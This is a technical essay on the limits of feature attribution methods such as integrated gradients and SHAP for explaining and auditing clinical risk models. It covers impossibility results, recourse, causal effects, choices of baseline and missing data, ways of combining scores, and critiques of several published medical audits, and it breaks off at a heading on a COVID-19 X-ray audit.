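A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, because the models that produce misleading attributions might be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with an average-case result. For a simple family of polynomials, the sign of the attribution is wrong about the model's local behavior at least a quarter of the time. The proof, in an appendix to the preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), assumes that the baselines have a mean of zero.

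The quadratic $4x(1-x)$ happens to give a similar figure. If we draw the input and the baseline independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average slope between them has the wrong sign exactly a quarter of the time. The raw attribution, before we divide it by the difference between input and baseline, has the wrong sign half the time. This is because the function has the same value at $x$ and $1-x$ but opposite slopes, so the attribution doesn't show which side of the peak the input is on.

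These functions are made up, so the experiments matter more. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested attributions on two tasks. The recourse task was to determine whether changing a feature in a given direction would move the prediction the way a person wants. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the prediction changes at all when a given feature changes near the input. For each method, they varied the attribution score required for a "yes" and plotted the true-positive and true-negative rates.

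The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance. Plain gradients did better on some of the tabular tasks. This fits the theory, since the gradient does not satisfy completeness and depends only on the model's behavior at the input.

This is strong evidence that the problem occurs outside contrived functions, because nobody designed these networks to defeat attribution methods. It doesn't give an error rate for clinical models. Attributions would mislead far less often for a risk model that is nearly linear in most of its laboratory values, and might mislead more often for one with strongly U-shaped responses. The result also depends on the size of the changes being considered, since the baseline is less remote when the changes are large.

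### Is this what attributions are for?

A defender of integrated gradients could reply that the theorem concerns a use the method wasn't designed for. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to divide the difference between two outputs among the features. The attribution of +0.64 does this correctly, since raising $x$ from 0 to 0.8 did raise the output by 0.64. The axioms don't guarantee that a further change in $x$ will have an effect in the same direction, just as a fair division of last year's profits among a firm's departments doesn't show which department should get more money next year.

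This reply is right about the mathematics, and Bilodeau and colleagues don't dispute that the scores add up. They mainly recommend defining the task before choosing a method. If the model class is rich, a method that satisfies completeness and linearity can't be relied on to also describe the model's local behavior.

The reply is less convincing as a defense of how people use attributions. In the United States, lenders must give the main reasons when they refuse credit, and many of them list the features with the largest attribution scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, note that these letters are meant partly to help people get a better result next time. A doctor who sees "blood pressure: +0.08" may also want to know how the predicted risk would change if the blood pressure changed. Many people will probably take the attribution to show this unless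 the display warns them against it.

Later work suggests that switching to another explanation method does not remove the problem. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions a model could be, given its prediction for one patient and what else we know about it. An explanation rules out some of these functions. They call it informative only if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. By this standard, even plain gradients are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable and its output is bounded, because such a function can have the reported slope at the patient's exact values and a very different slope at values extremely close to them.

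A tiny ripple like the one that moved credit between two features in an earlier example can cause this. The gradient and one prediction completely determine a linear function, but the gradient is uninformative if the model may have such ripples.

Günther and colleagues mention integrated gradients but prove their results for the gradient at the input, which isn't enough to compute integrated gradients. Their argument extends to the method fairly easily if there are at least two features. We can take any other function with the same prediction for the patient and replace its values with the model's inside a very thin tube around the line from the baseline to the input. The new function has the same attributions as the model but can behave differently for nearly every other patient.

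This standard is demanding, and a hospital could reasonably reject it as the only test. It measures what an explanation reveals about the model in general, at randomly drawn inputs. A doctor may care only about one patient, and the exact slope at that patient's values gives some information about that patient, even if it gives none about anyone else. Trained models are also not arbitrary differentiable functions, but attributions can't show that a particular model is simple enough, so someone has to show it another way.

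Gradient explanations become informative if the functions have small slopes and little curvature, and SHAP becomes informative for decision trees of small depth. An explanation can also become informative if the provider shows that it holds throughout a region around the patient. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a card to medical SHAP explanations. Before a doctor reads a positive score for age as "older means a higher predicted risk", the card would show several SHAP explanations, so that the doctor can see whether the scores are stable, and information on whether the scores track the prediction. The scores can track the prediction only if the features don't interact strongly. The provider has to state which conclusions are justified, so that the doctor doesn't have to know the theory.

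### Changing the feature and running the model again

The direct way to find out what the model would predict for a different value is to change the value and rerun the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Testing one specific change takes one extra run. For the earlier patient with creatinine and lactate both at 1, setting lactate to 0 lowers the predicted risk by about 38 percentage points, from 0.500 to 0.119. Lactate's attribution was 0.302, but it measures something different, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to agree.

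One can test how the output behaves over a whole range of small changes by sampling many altered inputs and counting how often the output rises, but this takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough for ten features, or 2,000 per feature. This is far more than the 50 gradient computations that the standard software uses for integrated gradients, but a small network can process 20,000 rows of laboratory values almost instantly. At the same number per feature, a record with 500 entries would need about a million evaluations, which might be too slow for every patient on a ward but is feasible for an audit of selected cases.

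Cheon and colleagues used direct querying to build a responsiveness score for people refused a loan. A feature's score is the share of possible changes to that feature that would turn the refusal into an approval. The score leaves out impossible changes, such as a lower age, and can account for changes that follow automatically, such as growing older while building up a longer credit history. When a feature has too many possible values to list, they sample 500 changes. If none of the 500 leads to approval, one can be 99 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 possible changes would.

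They then checked how often a list of the four features with the highest SHAP scores included at least one that could change the decision on its own. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple kind of model:

| Dataset | Refused applicants whom one change could help | Refused applicants whose SHAP list included such a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (heloc) | 41.0% | 22.7% |
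| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% |

The last column should be compared with the middle one, because no list can help an applicant for whom no single change is enough. Among applicants who had a useful feature, SHAP found one for a little over half in the home-loan data, nearly three quarters in Give Me Some Credit, and none in the German data. Only 9 of the 36 features in the German data can be changed at all, and SHAP doesn't account for this. Excluding the fixed features raised its result there to 34.9 percent, still less than half of what was possible. Cheon and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients, but it also doesn't account for which features people can change.

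They also found real cases like the hump in the quadratic example. One applicant was using 99 percent of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had reduced this to 66 percent, but not to 55 percent. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 dollars and could get approval only by lowering it by at least 581 dollars. A single signed score can't represent either case, whatever method produces it.

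Even a perfect score for each feature would work poorly near a peak. With $4x(1-x)$, the better way to lower the output is to reduce $x$ at 0.49 but raise it at 0.51. A score that shows the better direction must either jump between these two nearly identical patients or pass through zero, which would suggest that changing $x$ is pointless when either direction works. Direct querying avoids this problem because it can report both directions.

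Querying the model directly, by changing a feature and rerunning it, also has limits. Catching cases like the earlier one of two alarming findings requires changing features together. Ten features form 45 pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly when larger groups are included. Changing one laboratory value alone can also create an input unlike the data the model was trained on. But direct querying can avoid fractional values for a diagnosis, which occur along the line from a baseline of zeros, and it makes clear which two patients are being compared.

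### A lower prediction is not a healthier patient

Querying the model directly shows what it would output, which may differ from what would happen to the patient. A drug that removed lactate from her blood without treating the lack of oxygen in her tissues would lower her predicted risk from 0.500 to 0.119, but it might leave her just as likely to die.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid with a model that uses their symptoms. An infected visitor who takes cough drops can change the prediction without changing her infection. The model may be accurate for people who haven't tried to influence it. It has correctly learned that coughing is associated with infection, but that doesn't mean stopping the cough would cure anyone.

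Real treatments also change more than one feature. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues that an action should be treated as an intervention whose effects spread to downstream features. If a doctor restores the patient's circulation, her lactate falls and her kidneys may recover too. With both values back to average, the model would predict a risk of 0.047, compared with 0.119 if only lactate changed. Predicting these downstream effects requires knowledge of how the body works, which the model doesn't contain.

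An accurate model sometimes has to give a treatment an attribution with the opposite sign from its real effect. Steroids raise the white cell count, as infections do, so they offer another explanation for a high count. A model that estimates the chance of infection from the white cell count and steroid use should therefore treat steroids as evidence against infection, and a negative attribution for steroids would describe it correctly. But steroids weaken the immune system, so a doctor who prescribed them because of that score would put the patient in more danger. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a similarly misleading sign in a simple diabetes example, where high values of one feature get negative Shapley values. It concludes that even checking whether a model behaves correctly requires knowledge of cause and effect, since a sign that looks wrong may be right for prediction.

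*CAS* (2026) writes the two questions side by side. Attribution methods such as SHAP explain

$$f(x) - f_{\text{base}},$$

the difference between the model's prediction and a reference prediction. Someone choosing a treatment wants to know

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x\big],$$

where $Y(a_1)$ is the patient's outcome with the treatment, $Y(a_0)$ is her outcome without it, and the average is over patients with the same features $x$. The model $f$ doesn't appear in the second expression at all. A treatment can have a large effect and still contribute little to the prediction, for example if nearly every patient receives it.

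Estimating the second quantity from health records requires assumptions that no attribution method checks. The treatment must be well defined. Among patients with the same recorded features, some must be treated and some untreated, and the two groups must not differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Hospital records often violate these conditions because doctors give treatments to the patients they are most worried about. They may treat every patient with a very high lactate, leaving no untreated patients for comparison.

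## How are clinical risk models audited with integrated gradients?

An auditor uses integrated gradients to learn what a clinical risk model relies on and to find faults that its accuracy doesn't reveal. The method needs a fixed-length list of numbers and a baseline, but a health record is a list of events of any length, and most possible tests were never done. The auditor must therefore decide how to represent an absent diagnosis, how to treat missing results, and how to combine thousands of scores into a ranking. Each choice can change which features rank highest.

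### A baseline for diagnosis codes

For the BERT-LER model, Du and colleagues compare each record with one whose embeddings are all zeros. No code has that embedding, so the network may respond to it oddly. The scores also depend on where the zero point happens to lie, as the earlier example of shifted embeddings showed.

In *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026) use the mean input embedding of their validation data as the baseline, aiming to keep the points between the baseline and the record close to typical sequences. The mean also solves the zero-point problem, because adding a vector to every embedding shifts the mean by the same vector, so the distance from the baseline and the slopes along the line stay the same.

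A mean baseline changes what the scores mean. Suppose a model adds up a contribution from each entry in the record, and three entries contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to the logit. With a baseline of zeros and no constant terms, these are also their scores. If the average entry contributes 0.3, a mean baseline subtracts that from each score, giving -0.2, -0.1 and +0.3. The first two entries raise the risk, but by less than an average entry would, so they look protective to anyone who doesn't know the baseline.

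Some networks, such as BERT-LER, receive the dates of events separately from the embeddings. With either baseline, the baseline record then has the same dates as the real one, so integrated gradients assigns no score to timing. If five asthma visits in a week lead to a higher predicted risk than five visits in five years, the difference can appear only in the scores of the visits themselves.

Amirahmadi and colleagues tested the mean baseline on two tasks, predicting new heart failure in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and early death in the MDC dataset. Removing the entries that scored highest with the mean baseline changed the prediction more than removing those that scored highest with the usual baseline. Keeping only the mean baseline's top entries also preserved the prediction better. Both tests delete entries, so the results may depend on what replaces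 them.

They also wanted shorter explanations, because a record with hundreds of entries gets hundreds of scores. Their method, GS-IG, keeps the straight line but changes the speed along it to $\alpha(t) = t^\theta$. For each record, it chooses the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\sum_j a_{ij}^2},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the score of coordinate $j$ of entry $i$. This measure fell by 9 to 18 percent, with a negligible change in the deletion results.

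It is doubtful how much shorter this makes an explanation. If $g(\alpha)$ is the slope at position $\alpha$, a change of variables gives

$$\int_0^1 g(t^\theta)\,\theta t^{\theta-1}\,dt = \int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

so the exact scores don't depend on the speed. A different $\theta$ can change them only through approximation error, or if the calculation leaves out the factor $\theta t^{\theta-1}$. Without that factor, $\theta = 1/2$ weights each slope by $2\alpha$, which is twice the weight in the path-sampled method, and the scores no longer need to add up to the change in output.

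The measure also falls when all the scores shrink. For two entries with one coordinate each, scores of 1 and 0 give a total of 1, while scores of 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.8. The second total is lower even though neither entry stands out. Counting the entries needed to reach 80 percent of the total absolute score would show more directly whether the explanation had become shorter.

### Tests that nobody ordered

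Most laboratory values are missing at any given time. In *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues (2026) found a lactate result in only 3.58 percent of the hours that MIMIC-IV patients spent in intensive care. A network that processes one hour at a time still needs an input value for each hour without a result.

One solution is to enter 0 for a missing result and add an indicator that is 1 if the test took place and 0 if it didn't. With a baseline of all zeros, the indicator then gets a separate score. If a patient's lactate is average, its standardised value gets a score of zero, but the indicator can still get credit because somebody ordered the test. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on doctors' worries should therefore keep the two scores separate. The scores aren't perfectly reliable, because the line from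 baseline to input passes through indicator values such as 0.5, which no patient has.

Another solution is to carry the last result forward. The score for lactate at three in the morning may then belong to a blood sample from the previous evening. Mamandipoor and colleagues instead estimated each hour's values with 18 models, one for each test, using information such as vital signs, drugs, ventilator settings and earlier results. When creatinine gets a high score in the final model, the real reason may be the drug or the low blood pressure that led to the estimate. Integrated gradients can't attribute the score to those inputs, because the 18 models use decision trees.

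### Adding up hours and patients

Suppose a patient's lactate gets a score of +0.3 in one hour and -0.3 in another. The signed sum is 0, which suggests that lactate played no role. The sum of absolute values is 0.6.

Such scores arise when a model responds to trends. For example, a model might add $0.3(l_2 - l_1)$ to the risk, where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are a patient's standardised lactate values in two successive hours. If both values are 1, a baseline of zeros gives scores of -0.3 and +0.3. The signed sum is zero, which correctly shows that lactate didn't change the patient's risk overall, but an auditor who relied on it to check whether the model uses lactate would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

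Combining patients adds another opportunity for scores to cancel. Here are three features scored in two hours for each of two patients:

| | Lactate | Heart rate | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | +0.3, -0.3 | +0.2, +0.2 | +0.1, +0.1 |
| Patient B | +0.3, -0.3 | -0.2, -0.2 | +0.1, +0.1 |
| Signed sum of all scores | 0 | 0 | **0.4** |
| Signed sum for each patient, then the average absolute value | 0 | **0.4** | 0.2 |
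| Absolute value of every score, summed for each patient, then averaged | **0.6** | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each rule ranks a different feature first. Taking absolute values has a drawback too, because noise accumulates. A score that alternates between +0.05 and -0.05 for twelve hours also adds up to 0.6. Reporting both sums helps, since the auditor can then check the individual hours wherever the absolute sum is large but the signed sum is near zero.

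*Explainable multimodal deep learning models for variable-length sequences in critically ill patients* estimates how much structured data and notes contribute across the hours of stays that differ in length. If an auditor simply adds up scores like these, a patient who stayed for 200 hours can outweigh many who stayed for 12.

### Explaining an alert against the patient's own past

Some hospitals use early-warning systems that alert a doctor when a patient's predicted risk rises. An explanation that compares the patient with an average patient might list the same chronic problems at every alert, but the doctor needs to know what has changed since she last saw the patient. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019), Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues therefore built the baseline from the patient's own record.

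Let $t_0$ be the time of the last visit and $t_1$ the time of the alert. Up to $t_0$, the baseline is identical to the record. After $t_0$, it replaces each result with the latest result of the same test from before the visit. They give an example with a patient's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, where the aim is to explain the change in risk between 1:30 and 3 pm:

| Time | Record | Baseline | Difference |
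|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pm | 99.0 | 99.0 | 0 |
| 1 pm | 100.1 | 100.1 | 0 |
| 2 pm | 100.2 | 100.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 pm | 100.9 | 100.1 | 0.8 |

Only the last two readings can get a nonzero score, because only they differ from the baseline. A value that was abnormal before the visit and hasn't changed gets zero. The score also depends on how the model behaves at values between the baseline and the reading. At a temperature of 102°F, a small change may hardly affect the predicted risk, but the line from 98°F to 102°F crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the predicted risk may change sharply. A test first done after $t_0$ has no earlier result to carry forward, so it needs a separate rule.

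The baseline keeps the time and type of every test and changes only the results. The scores therefore don't explain the whole rise in risk. If $F$ is the model's prediction at $t_1$, $x$ is the real record and $b$ is the baseline, then

$$p_{t_1} - p_{t_0} = \big[F(x) - F(b)\big] + \big[F(b) - p_{t_0}\big].$$

Completeness means that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(b)$. Suppose the predicted risk rises from 0.20 to 0.40, but the model would have predicted 0.32 on $b$, where every new result matches the old one. The scores then total 0.08. The other 0.12 comes from which tests the staff ordered and when, and from the passage of time. Hardt and colleagues warn that a result often exists because a worried clinician ordered the test. An auditor can run the model once on $b$ to measure how much such orders may have contributed.

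Researchers tested the method on a model that predicts death in hospital, using more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. An alert occurred when a patient's predicted risk had risen by at least half since the morning round and was now at least 0.2. An intensive-care doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether each method's three top-ranked laboratory results or vital signs showed that the patient had deteriorated. A second test used 100 cases of acute kidney injury, which the researchers defined by creatinine and urine output alone, so a correct explanation had to rank one of these first.

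| Method | Share of top three results that convinced the raters | Share of kidney cases with a correct top result |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Change in risk at each new result | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Odds ratio | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Integrated gradients came first in both tests, but its lead over the odds ratio is well within the margin of error. For the alerts, the 95 percent intervals are 0.47 to 0.68 for integrated gradients and 0.42 to 0.62 for the odds ratio. The odds ratio measures how often patients with a given result die and doesn't involve the network. The raters' approval is therefore evidence that the results were medically relevant, but not that the network relied on them. Hardt and colleagues also used a separate model to trigger the alerts, and they acknowledge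 that the explanations may not be faithful to it.

The kidney test comes closer to checking the explanation itself, because the definition of the outcome is known. But it can't show whether, in the 45 cases where the top result was neither creatinine nor urine output, the network relied on something else or the method credited the wrong result.

One patient with suspected sepsis shows why the personal baseline is useful. Her predicted risk rose from 62.3 to 86.2 percent. The odds ratio picked out a high temperature, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100 percent, but all three had been abnormal earlier too. Integrated gradients picked out low urine output and two blood pressure readings, which had dropped from 72 to 55 and from 95 to 74. A doctor might not have reacted to these pressures in another patient, but the raters found all three results convincing.

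The explanations could include only approved tests. Hardt and colleagues left out red blood cell distribution width, for example, because doctors don't have a good understanding of why it predicts outcomes, although predictive models often use it. This restriction makes sense for a bedside display, but in an audit it would remove some of the features most worth investigating.

Their paper also investigates a strange association more thoroughly than most published audits do. A tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) of 500 millilitres was associated with a high risk of death, even though it is normal. One possible reason was that the hospital records this value only for patients on a ventilator, who are sicker than others. But the association remained when they compared only ventilated patients, so this could not be the whole explanation. Doctors probably set a fixed volume, commonly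 500, more often for the most serious cases, and may switch to a different setting as patients improve.

### Top words in clinical notes

An early example of an incomplete audit appears in *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The model predicted death in hospital from admission notes and measurements such as vital signs and laboratory tests. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.838 in held-out patients and 0.767 in patients from other hospitals. Gao, Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients to score each word in the notes and SHAP to score the measurements.

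The high-scoring words included "in", "to" and "with", which Gao and colleagues set aside because such common words have little potential to distinguish one prognosis from another. A clinical expert then interpreted the remaining words, led by "failure" and "pain", and the team concluded that the ranking had "face validity".

The common words that the team set aside were the most interesting finding for an audit. If their scores are right, the model relies on something associated with these words, such as a hospital's template or a doctor's writing style. If the scores are wrong, there is no reason to trust the scores for "failure" and "pain" either. The common words may also have ranked high only because of how the team combined scores across patients.

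Note length is another possible cause. The model splits long notes into chunks and uses the highest prediction among them as the patient's risk. If each chunk independently has a 10 percent chance of exceeding some threshold by accident, a patient with five chunks has a 41 percent chance of exceeding it. Comparing patients with equally long notes, or deleting the common words and rerunning the model, would have tested these explanations.

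The interpretation of the other words shows how easily people can find a plausible story. Every patient in the study had heart failure, so it isn't obvious why "failure" should separate those who died from those who survived. The expert linked "shock" to mental well-being, but in intensive care the word usually refers to a collapse of the circulation. Gao and colleagues do acknowledge that negation can completely change the meaning of a word like "fall", and they plan to account for it.

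Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, avoided the problem of common words by first converting notes into medical concepts. They predicted whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They developed recurrent networks on 284,302 patients in Chicago and tested them on 248,055 in Wisconsin. For the audit, they took a balanced sample of 5,000 Wisconsin patients and calculated the importance of concept $j$ as

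$$I_j = \ln\!\left(\frac{N}{n_j}\right)\sum_{\text{stays}}\ \sum_{\text{times}}\ \sum_{\text{coordinates}} \mathrm{IG},$$

where $N$ is 5,000 and $n_j$ is the number of stays in which the concept appears. They don't specify the baseline beyond calling it the input's "baseline values".

The logarithm is meant to correct for how common a concept is, but the resulting score still depends on frequency. Suppose a concept contributes the same amount $m$ in every stay where it appears. Its importance is then $m\,n_j \ln(N/n_j)$, which is largest when $n_j = N/e$, or about 1,839 stays. A concept that appears in 50 stays gets 230$m$, one in 1,839 stays gets 1,839$m$, and one in all 5,000 gets zero, however much the model relies on it. Because all the sums are signed, the contributions of a concept that raises predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others can also cancel out. Concepts from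 one note can count again at later time points, which gives long stays extra weight.

The most important concepts included "nothing by mouth", "chemotherapy", "transplanted tissue" and "dialysis procedure". Kotula and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for showing clinicians useful terms from the notes, and they didn't test any specific suspicion about the model. Staff often tell patients to take nothing by mouth before an operation, so the model may partly be detecting plans staff have already made, including planned moves to intensive care. Excluding patients with a scheduled procedure would be a simple way to test this.

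They also explained only the simplest model that used notes, because it suited the method best. It had the lowest area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy that suits rare outcomes. Its score was 0.158, compared with 0.199 for a model without notes and 0.208 for the best model with them. A hospital would be more likely to use one of the better models, which may rely on different concepts.

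### Plausible risk factors for pancreatic cancer

In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the diagnosis and drug histories of US military veterans. The dataset has 15.9 million patients, 19,426 of whom developed pancreatic cancer. For predicting cancer within three years, the area under the ROC curve was 0.822 with both diagnoses and drugs, 0.789 with diagnoses alone and 0.763 with drugs alone.

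The paper describes its baseline for integrated gradients only as "uninformative". It ranks each code by the share of its occurrences that scored in the top 10 percent of a patient's history. This prevents a code from ranking high just because it is common, but a code that appears in only a few histories can reach 100 percent by luck. The published list gives the ranks without the percentages, so readers can't tell how far the codes are above the 10 percent or so expected from random scores.

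High blood pressure and diabetes top the list of diagnoses, and acute pancreatitis is fourth. The drugs include lisinopril, simvastatin, aspirin, metformin and insulin. Zheng and colleagues relate ten of the twenty entries to published research on cancer, through high blood sugar, inflammation or fat metabolism. They don't discuss the others, such as glaucoma, vitamin B12 and the stool softener docusate. Some of these may be shortcuts, side effects of ageing or early signs of the cancer, and an auditor would look at them first.

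A match between a model's top features and medical knowledge can prove little, as the example of metformin shows. In their introduction, Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that patients who take metformin have a lower risk of pancreatic cancer. When it appears among the most predictive drugs, they explain it as a sign of diabetes, which is associated with a higher risk. Either could be true, but the list doesn't show whether metformin raised or lowered the predicted risk, so its presence would have seemed plausible in both cases.

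The choice of patients also makes surprises less likely. The analysis covers the 1,000 training histories with the highest predicted risk and the 1,000 with the lowest. Zheng and colleagues chose confident predictions partly because they expected the attributions for these to look reasonable. An auditor looking for faults would want cases where the attributions might look unreasonable, such as patients whom the model confidently but wrongly placed at high risk.

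The researchers did properly test, without integrated gradients, whether the model depended too much on diagnoses made shortly before the cancer diagnosis. These can be symptoms that any doctor would recognize, such as jaundice, and a model that depends on them would add little. The researchers therefore removed the last three months of data before the cancer diagnosis and retrained the model. It was less accurate, as they had expected, but still useful. Comparing the two models' attributions could have shown which codes from those months the first model had relied on.

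### Kidney failure and the problem of trends

Mamandipoor and colleagues used their estimated laboratory values to predict which intensive-care patients would later need renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis. They trained a recurrent network on pre-2020 data from the first 12 hours of each stay. With estimated values, the area under the ROC curve was 0.951, compared with 0.923 when they carried the last result forward. The gap was larger for patients admitted from 2020 to 2022, with areas of 0.944 and 0.878.

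They give an all-zero sequence as an example of a baseline for the attributions. For each patient, they summed each feature's signed scores over the 12 hours and took the absolute value, then averaged the results over patients (the second rule in the earlier table). The most influential estimated values included anion gap, creatinine, ionized calcium, hemoglobin, chloride, bicarbonate and base excess.

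Summing a feature's hourly scores before taking the absolute value is a poor fit for predicting renal replacement therapy, which Mamandipoor and colleagues chose because its use depends heavily on trends in laboratory results. If the network responds to a rise in creatinine, the early hours get negative scores and the late hours positive ones, which partly cancel in the sum. A feature that matters mainly through its trend can therefore rank too low. Summing the absolute scores as well would show whether this happened.

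The ranking also divides credit among features that contain almost the same information. Laboratories usually calculate the anion gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. As with the duplicate columns discussed earlier, networks that make the same predictions for every real patient could divide the credit among these four values differently. The anion gap's high rank is therefore better evidence that the group matters than that the anion gap itself does.

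Doctors use creatinine and blood acidity to decide who needs dialysis, so it is unsurprising that these values rank high. The result shows that the network has no obvious fault, but not whether it predicts kidney failure or the habits of one hospital's doctors, which the study wasn't designed to test.

### Highlighted heartbeats after a stroke

The model with the most impressive accuracy had the least thorough audit. In *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) monitored 30 patients after a stroke. Their network processes 15 seconds of data at a time, including the electrocardiogram (ECG), breathing, the pulse wave at the finger and 14 other measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. It estimates whether the patient's brain function will deteriorate in the next half hour, with an area under the ROC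 curve of 0.9996.

The test set contains a tenth of the patients, or about three people. Each supplies thousands of overlapping windows, but windows from the same patient are far from independent. A result this close to perfect should make an auditor suspect that the network has learned something peculiar to these recordings. Zhang and colleagues checked for overfitting by keeping each patient's data within one part of the split and repeating the training with five different splits. This makes simple leakage less likely, but it can't rule out a peculiarity that all 30 recordings share.

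They present the attributions as pictures, without stating a baseline or summarising the results across patients. One picture highlights parts of the ECG, such as the sharp spike in each heartbeat. Another colours each vital sign by whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk during the 15 seconds. They conclude that the model "precisely locates pathological features", but nobody had marked in advance where those features were.

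The spike could also stand out just because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient at each point by that point's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is a flat line at zero, the spike is the part of the heartbeat farthest from it. A network with random weights might highlight the same place, as one did with the bird's outline in the image tests. Scrambling the weights and recalculating the attributions would be an easy way to check.

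Another experiment in the same paper raises doubts about how much the waveforms matter. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the waveforms, the area under the curve rose slightly to 0.9999. The F1 score fell from 0.984 to 0.953, so the waveforms seem to help at the chosen alarm threshold. But most of the model's ability to separate the two groups must come from the 14 other measurements or from information they share with the waveforms. Comparing the total absolute attribution scores of the waveforms and the measurements would have been more informative than a picture of a heartbeat.

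### What the papers disclose

A reader can judge an attribution only if she knows how the team computed it. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a reporting checklist with ten items, which they describe as a proposal rather than a standard that the field has adopted:

1. the model and the exact output that the scores explain, such as a probability or a logit
2. what counts as a feature, and whether the authors grouped, filtered or took absolute values of the scores
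3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path and the number of steps
6. the axioms that the method satisfies
7. the approximation error and any randomness
8. the result of at least one randomization test
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply in this setting

The paper's own example, for an image classifier, covers all ten items in one paragraph. It gives the strength of the blur in the baseline, the number of steps on the path (200), and the error compared with 2,000 steps (below 1 percent).

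The main texts of the five audits contain much less:

| Study | Baseline | Steps | How the scores were combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Lists the words removed, but gives no formula |
| Kotula and colleagues | Not specified | Not stated | Full formula |
| Zheng and colleagues | "Uninformative" | Not stated | Described in words |
| Mamandipoor and colleagues | All zeros, as an example | Not stated | Described in words |
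| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Individual pictures only |

The unreported baseline is the most serious gap, because attribution scores are measured relative to the baseline. Zheng and colleagues used Captum, but readers can't tell whether they kept its default baseline and number of steps. None of the five main texts reports a randomization test or a measure of how faithful or stable the attributions are. Amirahmadi and colleagues, whose paper is about the method itself, specify their baseline and report two measures of faithfulness.

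Several papers rely on the method's reputation instead. Zhang and colleagues consider it suitable for their network because of Sensitivity and implementation invariance, and Gao and colleagues call it reliable because earlier work found it stable. Zheng and colleagues, however, warn that the scores don't isolate one feature's effect, since each score depends on the other features in the patient's history.

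Following the checklist would make these audits easier to reproduce and compare, but not better at finding faults, because none of the ten items requires auditors to state what they suspected or what result would have counted against the model. Auditors could complete the whole list and still only match the top features to the medical literature. For the kidney model, an eleventh item might state that the auditors wanted to know whether the network uses the trend in creatinine, and would test this by reversing the order of the twelve hourly values to see whether the predicted risk changed.

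## Can an audit find a shortcut that nobody suspected?

A shortcut can go undetected in every test on data that resemble the training data. Suppose a team trains a model to predict a disease, using equal numbers of patients from two hospitals. The disease affects 5 percent of the patients at hospital A and 50 percent at hospital B. A model that recognizes the hospital and ignores everything else about the patient has an area under the ROC curve of 0.78, because most sick patients are at B. Within either hospital its area is 0.50, the same as guessing. Testing on randomly held-out patients wouldn't reveal this, since they come from the same two hospitals with the same disease rates.

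Janizek (2022) describes two real cases in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*. A pneumonia classifier learned to tell which of two hospital systems an X-ray came from, and did worse on X-rays from a third system. A hip-fracture classifier relied on the scanner model, the hospital department, and patient details such as age. When its auditors rebalanced the test data so that these factors no longer differed between patients with and without fractures, the classifier did no better than chance.

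Some shortcuts in health records look medically plausible. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out that hospitals finalize diagnosis codes only after discharge. Its example is a patient who arrives with abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. A model that predicts death from the finished record can use the code for the cardiac arrest, which happened several days after the patient arrived. The code would probably rank near the top in an attribution audit, and a doctor would find that sensible. Comparing the top features with medical knowledge, as most of the audits in the previous section did, would miss the fault.

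To expose a shortcut, an attribution method has to give it a high score when the model uses it and a low score when the model doesn't. The auditor also has to look at cases that contain the shortcut, explain the output it is linked to, and recognize it as a shortcut. The axioms guarantee none of this, and the impossibility theorem shows that an auditor can't reliably tell from the scores whether a small change in a feature would affect the prediction. Evidence that an audit can find an unsuspected shortcut therefore has to come from experiments.

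### The COVID-19 X-ray audit

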